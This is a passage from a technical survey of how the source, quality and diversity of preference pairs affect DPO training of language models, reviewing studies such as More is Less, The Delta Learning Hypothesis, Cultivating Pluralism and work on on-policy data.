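Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a much larger effect in safety training. They gave the same kind of SFT to six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then built several preference datasets from the same 10,000 prompts, varying the source of the responses, and ran DPO on each dataset.

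With prompts from UltraFeedback, the source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58%, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 63% with every source. According to the paper's abstract, multi-model data improves general performance, but these scores show no such gain.

The results were very different with prompts from SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that Xu and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a separate collection. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness score. They also report a cruder keyword measure, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table averages both measures over the six models.

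| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attacks that succeeded (GPT-4o) | Attacks that succeeded (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own best, by reward model | Own worst | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs | SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from six similar models | 28% | 63% |
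| GPT-4o | Own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model | Own | 55% | 85% |
| SafeRLHF's chosen response | Own | 57% | 86% |

According to GPT-4o's scores, training on self-generated pairs produced the safest version of each of the six models. The advantage over the pool of 11 was sometimes small, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen-2-7B, which is well within the noise for 100 requests. By the keyword measure, the pool of 11 did better on average. GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. Still, the ranking of self-generated and pooled data is less certain than the main result suggests.

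The last three rows differ most from the others. In those rows, one source wrote every chosen response and the model itself wrote every rejected one, so knowing the source of a response is enough to tell whether it was chosen. In the pooled datasets, any of the models could supply either response. The pool of 11 models also did better than the pool of six, which suggests that adding generators is not harmful in itself, although the larger pool also included stronger models.

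Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. The DPO loss fell almost to zero in the first few steps, but the model remained easy to attack. When the model generated both responses itself, the classifier often confused the two and the loss fell gradually.

An easy shortcut, such as imitating GPT-4o's style, would be harmful because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates. If style alone opens a gap of 5 between a pair's two implicit rewards, the pair's weight drops from 50% to about 0.7%, even if the policy has not learned which requests to refuse.

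Across models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often with pairs whose responses were moderately hard for the classifier to tell apart. Pairs that were very hard to tell apart protected less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar responses may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

The feature behind the shortcut was not identified. In one set of runs, which paired SafeRLHF's chosen responses with the model's own, 51% of attacks succeeded. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses changed the success rate to 49%, removing stray formatting changed it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt changed it to 53%.

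How the responses were labelled may also explain part of the result. For self-generated and pooled data, a reward model compared the responses and labelled them. When GPT-4o or a larger model supplied the chosen response, nobody checked whether it was safer than the rejected one. If both were refusals, the label would reflect only style or detail. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often, even when the model wrote both.

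*DCRM* (2025) treats the source of the responses and the method of labelling as separate properties of a dataset, but the comparison in *More is Less* changes both. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also uses one fixed model for chosen responses and another for rejected ones, yet reports strong gains. Its two models belong to the same family, and when its researchers read the pairs, they found no single respect in which the larger model's responses were always better. Using a fixed model for each side may therefore do more harm when the two models' styles are easy to tell apart, though no experiment here tests this directly.

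### Whether the choice of judge matters

*Tulu 3* compared five language models as judges by having each label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, so only the labels differed. After DPO, the average benchmark score ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, so a developer could choose between these judges largely on cost.

However, many of the benchmarks have correct answers, and all five judges are language models that may favour similar responses. The result therefore does not show that one judge can represent a varied group of people.

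Labels from different sources may complement each other. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later open recipe, combines pairs labelled by a GPT model with pairs labelled by the known ranking of the models that generated them. Each kind of pair improved different benchmarks, and using both gave better overall performance than either alone. Combining them also adds generator models, so the gain may not come from the labels.

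### What people prefer and what models offer

Adding judges cannot help reveal how people's preferences differ if the responses they see are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked whether models produce enough variety to reveal these differences. They measured variety along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

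The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They chose one of four short responses to each prompt: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default answer. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on each dimension, excluding choices of the default answer. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own value labels 80% to 91% of the time.

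People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

Americans picked the default response 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so many people were content with what a model normally writes. The analysis behind this figure excludes those choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial minority of people still preferred survival values. Each person's score also rests on relatively few choices, so some of the spread is noise. Someone who picked at random would usually score near the middle, lower than the models.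 The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The sets of candidate responses used to collect preferences show the same homogeneity. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses independently from one model, a common way to build such a set. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response. Raising the temperature, which makes the sampling more random, did not reliably make the responses more varied in their values.

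### Why more labels cannot recover the missing preferences

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidates are secular, a religious user can pick the warmer or clearer one but cannot indicate that they wanted a religious answer. Asking a thousand more people to compare the same two candidates would show very accurately which secular answer people prefer, but not how many would have preferred a religious one.

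The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Let a response's reward be its general quality $q$ plus $w$ times a number $v$ that measures how traditional it is, so that $w$ is the strength of the user's preference for traditional answers. The probability that the first response wins, and the statistical information that one label gives about $w$, are

$$p = \sigma(\Delta q + w\,\Delta v), \qquad I(w) = p\,(1-p)\,(\Delta v)^2,$$

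where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta v$ are the differences between the two responses. If the responses are equally traditional, $\Delta v$ is zero and no number of labels reveals anything about $w$. If they differ by a tenth as much as they might, it takes about 100 times as many labels to estimate $w$ equally well. This is another case of the problem described earlier, in which comparisons of A with B leave C undetermined.

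Sampling more candidates is an inefficient remedy. If each independent sample has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance of containing a traditional response, and raising that chance to 60% would take about 22 samples.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling instead, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a prompt that asks one model to write four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". The average share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the prompt names neither value. The models could already write these responses but rarely did by default.

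The next experiment tested whether the wider candidates help training. It used 5,463 training prompts and 608 test prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations about values. Each prompt had four candidates, which were made into three pairs. A GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed one target value, so a correct method should learn that value. The table gives the results of SFT followed by DPO, as win rates against the original model. In each cell, the first figure is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the second for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

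| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

Pooling 21 models raised the average of the eight results only from 55% to 58%, while negatively correlated sampling from a single model raised it to 81%. The number of generators is therefore a poor measure of breadth when the generators share defaults. SFT alone and an online reinforcement-learning method showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the main obstacle was the candidates rather than DPO's loss.

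This experiment separates breadth from size better than most because its two single-model datasets have the same prompts, generator, judge and number of pairs. They may still differ in response quality, and the win rates measure only how strongly a response expresses the target value. One DPO run with the 70-billion-parameter model collapsed into counting or endless repetition until the researchers raised beta from 0.05 to 0.2. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the study does not establish whether the learned values carry over to other subjects or whether general ability suffers. The same judge labelled the data and scored the models, and it agreed with human labels about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension.

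Community Alignment, a public dataset collected with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates came from negatively correlated sampling and one was an ordinary response. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where individuals disagree. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset had 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels, and does not record which annotator made each choice.

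A model trained on these disagreements may not reflect them, because ordinary DPO fits a single reward to everyone's labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular answer to a religious one, and the reference model gives both equally often. With beta at 0.1, the policy that minimises the loss gives the secular answer about 58 times as often as the religious one. To serve both groups, a developer would have to use data on who chose which answer, for example by training on each group's labels separately.

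## Quality of the pairs and pairs written by other models

Replacing the chosen responses in a dataset with a stronger model's usually improves their quality, widens the quality gap between them and the rejected responses, and makes them less likely under the policy. These properties can also vary separately. The quality gap can be wider between two poor answers from small models than between two excellent answers. Answers sampled from the policy are usually likely under it, whether they are good or bad.

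### How much the chosen response matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected ones. It used a reward model to rank five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, then built datasets that each paired different ranks. It ran DPO with each dataset on *Tulu 3*'s 8-billion-parameter SFT model. The table gives averages over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

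| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |

The quality of the chosen response affected the AlpacaEval 2 score more than the quality of the rejected one. Changing the chosen response from best to low lowered the score by 10.7 points when the rejected response was the worst. Changing the rejected response from worst to high lowered it by only 2.9 points when the chosen response was the best. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap within a pair, but the gap can't explain most of this difference. Training on best-over-high pairs led to a score 7.8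 points higher than training on low-over-worst pairs, although the responses in both kinds of pair are one rank apart.

The researchers report no consistent effect from the quality of the rejected response. But on UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell at every step as the rejected response improved, which suggests that a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps a little. With about 4,600 prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, the scores showed no clear trend.

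Their next experiment controlled the reward scores of the responses more directly:

| Average reward of chosen response | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate falls whenever the chosen response's reward falls, while the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards sometimes rises and sometimes falls. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap by 1.6 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 raised the win rate by 0.8 points.

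Even the narrowest gap, 1.34, is fairly large. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring response at that gap wins about 79% of comparisons. The experiment therefore does not test pairs whose responses are almost equally good.

### What the theory predicts

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss from the distributions of the chosen responses, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones, $\pi_l$:

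$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula holds even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences, but it requires the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt to be independent draws. They are independent if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, but not if a judge picks the better of two responses. In the earlier example with four responses, A beat B in 75% of comparisons and beta was 0.5. DPO made A nine times as likely as B, but the formula gives 81 times as likely.

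The researchers infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits the quality of the trained model. They consider the case in which beta is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses. Then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained policy reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses. But when beta is 0.1, the same formula gives a policy proportional to $\pi_w^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}$, which exaggerates whatever sets the chosen responses apart from the reference model's. The limit is therefore specific to setting beta to 1.

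Their analysis also covers a kind of online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Early in training, or with a small beta, the weight on each pair is close to one half. Lowering the probability of fresh samples then has no effect on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

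What remains is approximately SFT on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The experiments fit this prediction. On UltraFeedback, plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the online method scored 37.6. On the other four benchmarks, the two differed by less than a point, but training on the stored pairs of best over worst beat both by 0.7 to 5.1 points. A well-chosen rejected response can therefore add something that neither SFT nor fresh samples provide.

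### Pairs of weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It claims that training on a pair of responses can improve a model even if both are worse than the model's own, provided one is clearly better than the other. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

To test the claim, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then trained two Llama models on what was left and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

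| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weak responses damaged both models, while learning to prefer them to weaker ones helped slightly.

A more artificial experiment shows the mechanism clearly. It defined the quality of a response as its number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

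| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | None used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

No training response for the second row had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into one.

The formula above predicts this kind of overshoot. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model. A response with $k$ headings then has a ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ proportional to $1.5^k$. The best-fitting policy also follows a Poisson distribution, and its average is

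$$5.9\times 1.5^{1/\beta},$$

or about 8.9 when beta is 1 and 340 when beta is 0.1. If the chosen responses averaged 30 headings and the rejected ones 20, the ratio would still be proportional to $1.5^k$ and the policy would be the same. The number of headings in the chosen responses matters only relative to the number in the rejected ones.

In the real experiment, each pair contained one response with exactly three headings and one with exactly two, so the model had to extrapolate to other numbers of headings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem, similar to Kim and colleagues', under which unseen responses keep their probability. In the experiment, however, responses with 81 headings became common, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for all responses.

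The gains are much smaller on ordinary measures of quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. Training the larger model with DPO to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference instead lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on the larger model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

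The practical test used the *Tulu 3* prompts and SFT model. For the original *Tulu 3* data, models of up to 72 billion parameters wrote responses, and GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000. Training on pairs from the two small Qwen models described earlier produced a model that matched the *Tulu 3* model's performance on 11 benchmarks. Generating the chosen responses this way cut the computation for data generation to about 6% of the original.

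*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also includes a proof for logistic regression, a simple classifier, in which a student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse one's. The student can improve with high probability even if imitating either teacher would harm it.

For example, suppose the correct classifier gives two features weights of 1 and 0. The better teacher gives them weights of 0.5 and 1, and the worse one 0.1 and 1. Both teachers wrongly rely on the second feature, but they do so equally, so subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better one's cancels the mistake. The result is 0.4 and 0, which points in the same direction as the correct weights. If the better teacher relied more on the second feature than the worse one did, the difference would include that mistake too.

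### Whether the two accounts conflict

The evidence in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is mostly compatible. The first compares better and worse chosen responses but does not test whether they are better than what the policy can already write. Even its weakest UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs low-quality chosen responses with the worst rejected ones, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* claims that a model can improve without better chosen responses, not that they are useless. The papers also agree that SFT on poor responses is a bad idea and that, when the chosen response is fixed, DPO needs a worse rejected response to do more than imitate the chosen one.

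The two studies disagree about how much the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the chosen responses only need to be roughly as good as the starting model's, and that beyond this threshold the gap is the main influence on performance. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the gap had little effect once the chosen responses were fixed. Both studies trained the same *Tulu 3* SFT model, so the starting point can't explain the difference.

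The delta-learning study and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may differ on how much a wider quality gap helps because they labelled their pairs differently, though neither tests this explanation. The delta-learning recipe always chooses the larger model's response, although the smaller model sometimes writes a better one. A wider gap between the models makes such errors rarer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to score each response, so most of its labels were probably right even when the gap was narrow. If this explanation is correct, a wider gap helps mainly until nearly all the labels are right, after which better chosen responses matter more.

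The claim that chosen responses set a ceiling conflicts with the delta-learning results. Developers have good reason to use excellent responses when they have access to them, but they can otherwise still use weak pairs. The danger is that DPO amplifies every consistent difference between the two sources, as the headings experiment shows. Stylistic differences may explain why GPT-4o's responses worked poorly as chosen responses in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments.

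### When another model's pairs help

Even good pairs may suit one policy but not another. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used pairs of either stored UltraFeedback responses or new responses from the model being trained. A separate preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

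| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on stored ones, whereas Phi-2 always did better with stored responses and at first got worse when trained on its own. Zephyr needed stored pairs first and then its own responses, which took it to 33.3%, compared with only 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses.

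Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model seldom writes good responses, so sampling from it gives little information about what the judge prefers, and varied responses from other sources are more useful. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model writes reasonably good responses and benefits more from high-quality examples. A model can move from one stage to the other during training, as Zephyr appears to have done after its first round on stored pairs.

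Stored responses can differ from a model's own in variety and quality as well as in who wrote them, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. Sun and colleagues therefore added pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Like the UltraFeedback pairs, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but their responses were better and less varied.

| Source of pairs | Gain for untrained Zephyr | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
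|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

Training on Llama-3's pairs gave results much closer to those from Zephyr's own pairs than to those from UltraFeedback's, so being off-policy can't be the whole explanation. After the UltraFeedback round, Zephyr's own pairs seem clearly better than Llama-3's, but only when win rates are adjusted for length. The unadjusted rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

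Untrained Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback than from Llama-3's better responses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The reason may be UltraFeedback's greater variety, as Sun and colleagues argue. It may also be the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair, which the experiment did not hold constant. UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of very different ability, while two answers from Llama-3 may be about equally good.

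### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues propose a simple way to decide which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the developer takes two stored responses and two from the current policy. A preference model compares each stored response with each of the policy's, in four comparisons. The developer trains on the stored responses if they win more often overall, and on the policy's own responses otherwise.

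The justification starts from an ideal text distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its true reward. The source of pairs closer to this distribution should be the better one. Checking directly which source is closer would require comparing how each source and the judge rank the same responses. To simplify this, Sun and colleagues assume that each source always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, so it is enough to count how often the judge prefers each source's responses.

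The boundary score below is the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win, so a score above 0.5 favours training on them. (The paper prints the formula for the stored responses' share, but its algorithm and its interpretation of the scores require the policy's share.)

| Model | Before training | After a stored round | After a round on own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
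| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In 14 of these 15 cases, the score correctly predicts which source led to the better result after the next round of DPO. But in four of those cases the two results differ by less than a point. Both sources made untrained Pythia slightly worse.

The exception is Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 implies that another such round should help more than the stored pairs, but the stored pairs added 8.5 points and its own pairs added 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons with the stored ones. But the test is supposed to detect lower quality, and PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses, so which responses count as better depends on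 the judge.

Sun and colleagues found similar patterns with SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO, but the test also missed a serious failure. Llama-3 scored 0.66 on the test, yet its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it was trained on stored data and then on its own responses.

The test also doesn't match the theory of stages, because it measures which source writes better responses, not which is more varied. A source that gave the same excellent answer every time would win the comparisons while adding no variety. Llama-3's pairs, for example, were better than UltraFeedback's but helped untrained Zephyr less. The test is a reasonable first check on whether to use stored pairs or the model's own, but a poor way to choose between two outside sources.

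### Mixing the two sources

A developer can also combine off-policy and on-policy pairs in one dataset. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) did this for DPO and tested the mixture with two models on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Compared with off-policy pairs alone, the mixture raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.5 to 6.4 points and the average on benchmarks with reference answers by 0.6 to 1.4. A balanced mixture consistently worked best, although off-policy and on-policy pairs performed about equally well separately.

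*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested smaller shares by replacing part of the UltraFeedback data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained.

| Average reward of chosen response | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
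| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good chosen responses, a 10% share improved general conversation by 4.9 points and school maths by 1.4, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9. Scores on MMLU and on following precise instructions hardly changed. Doubling the share did not improve the results further.

When the chosen responses were poor, adding on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than 2 points. Replacing the poor responses with better ones raised it by 8.7 points without any on-policy pairs. A developer with weak stored data would therefore gain more from improving the chosen responses than from adding a few fresh rejected ones. The researchers did not test on-policy shares above 20%, arguing that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, so their results don't conflict with the balanced mixture in *SIMPLEMIX*.

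### Replacing a model's own pairs with another model's

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared training a model on its own responses with training it on another model's. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on 20,000 prompts in English and six other European languages. For each prompt and language, the model wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

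The table gives the change in EuroLLM's average score on EuroEval, a collection of language, reading and knowledge tests. EuroLLM was trained either separately on each language or once on all seven.

| Language | Own pairs, separate | aya pairs, separate | Own pairs, joint | aya pairs, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
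| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The largest gain was 3.6 points with EuroLLM's own pairs and 1.7 points with aya's. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that which model wrote the responses matters more than how good they are.

The evidence for this is thin. With separate training, the average gain was 0.7 points for EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.1 for aya's, but without Italian both averages are about 0.2. The Italian score combines only three tests, and most of its rise came from a 9.4-point gain on one of them. Joint training gives better support, with average gains without Italian of 0.7 for EuroLLM's pairs and 0.25 for aya's. In Danish, however, aya's pairs worked better under both kinds of training.

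The reward model also gave aya's responses lower scores than EuroLLM's in every language, so weaker chosen responses could explain the smaller gains. Aya's responses may have varied less too, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM's at 0.7. The lower temperature would leave less difference between the chosen and rejected responses. A fairer test would use another model whose responses match EuroLLM's in quality and variety.

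One part of the result supports delta learning, because training on comparisons between two weak responses did much less harm than training the model to copy the better one. SFT on aya's highest-scoring responses lowered EuroLLM's average in every language, by 2.5 to 10.3 points. DPO on pairs from the same weak source brought little improvement, but it never lowered the average by more than 0.7 points.

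### Why offline does not mean off-policy

EuroLLM's own pairs came from a fixed dataset, just as aya's did, so the comparison is about off-policy data and not about offline training.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared offline and online training in a small test. On the Danish tests, EuroLLM gained about 0.6 points from offline training on stored pairs, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases. However, the online version sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as suggestive.

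*OffSeeker*'s title claims that online reinforcement learning is not all a research agent needs. DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs improved its 8-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions. The DPO training needed no paid web searches, whereas 50 steps of online reinforcement learning in a trial run cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

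These results give limited support to offline training. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored higher on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. *OffSeeker*'s SFT model had already matched or beaten WebExplorer on two of them, so DPO was not responsible for the whole result.

The attempts in *OffSeeker*'s preference pairs came from its own SFT model, so its results are not evidence that another model's pairs work well. The developers used text from other models earlier, when they fine-tuned the base model on 33,000 research attempts by proprietary models, after checking the final answers and removing attempts with faulty reasoning or invented search results. This fine-tuning gave the model a new skill, and DPO then taught it to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones. Zephyr's most successful training order was similar,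 with outside material first and the model's own responses second, although Zephyr learned from outside pairs through DPO rather than SFT.

*OffSeeker* does not test DPO on another model's attempts, so its results don't show how much it helped that the pairs were the model's own. The pairs are public, and a team that uses them to train a different model will be training off-policy from the first step.

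## Stored pairs against pairs refreshed during training

A developer can keep the data close to the policy by sampling new pairs from the policy as it changes. This takes more computation than reusing stored pairs, and it is not obvious why it should help, because the model that judges the new responses was often trained on the stored pairs.

### How online DPO works

In online DPO, the current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a judge, usually a reward model, marks a better and a worse one. The developer updates the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, then samples again from the updated policy. The reference model usually stays the same, so only the source of the pairs differs from offline training.

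Alternating between generating answers and training at every step is slow, so many developers use a batched form called iterative DPO. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a version that divides the prompts into equal subsets. The policy answers every prompt in the first subset, a reward model scores the answers, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before moving to the next subset. With 60,000 prompts and three subsets, for example, the policy would train on 20,000 pairs per round. The pairs would be strictly on-policy only for the first update of each round.

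A common way to limit the cost of labelling is to train a reward model on the stored pairs and use it to label everything the policy generates later. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point out that this makes any advantage of online training puzzling. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, so its labels on new responses shouldn't add any.

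### A comparison at equal distance from the starting model

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested online and offline training under these conditions. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, giving harmless answers, and answering prompts from Chatbot Arena. The policies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model, trained on the original human labels, stood in for human judgement. It relabelled all the stored pairs and later evaluated the trained policies.

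Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses. Both policies used the IPO loss, so they differed only in where their training responses came from and which model labelled them. The online policy had no access to the 11-billion-parameter judge during training.

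One study compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. Under both kinds of training, performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence, online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The differences were largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

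Tang and colleagues gave offline training one advantage by trying several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policies but only one configuration for the online ones. However, they did not count the cost of generating and labelling responses, so the result does not show which method is better for a fixed budget.

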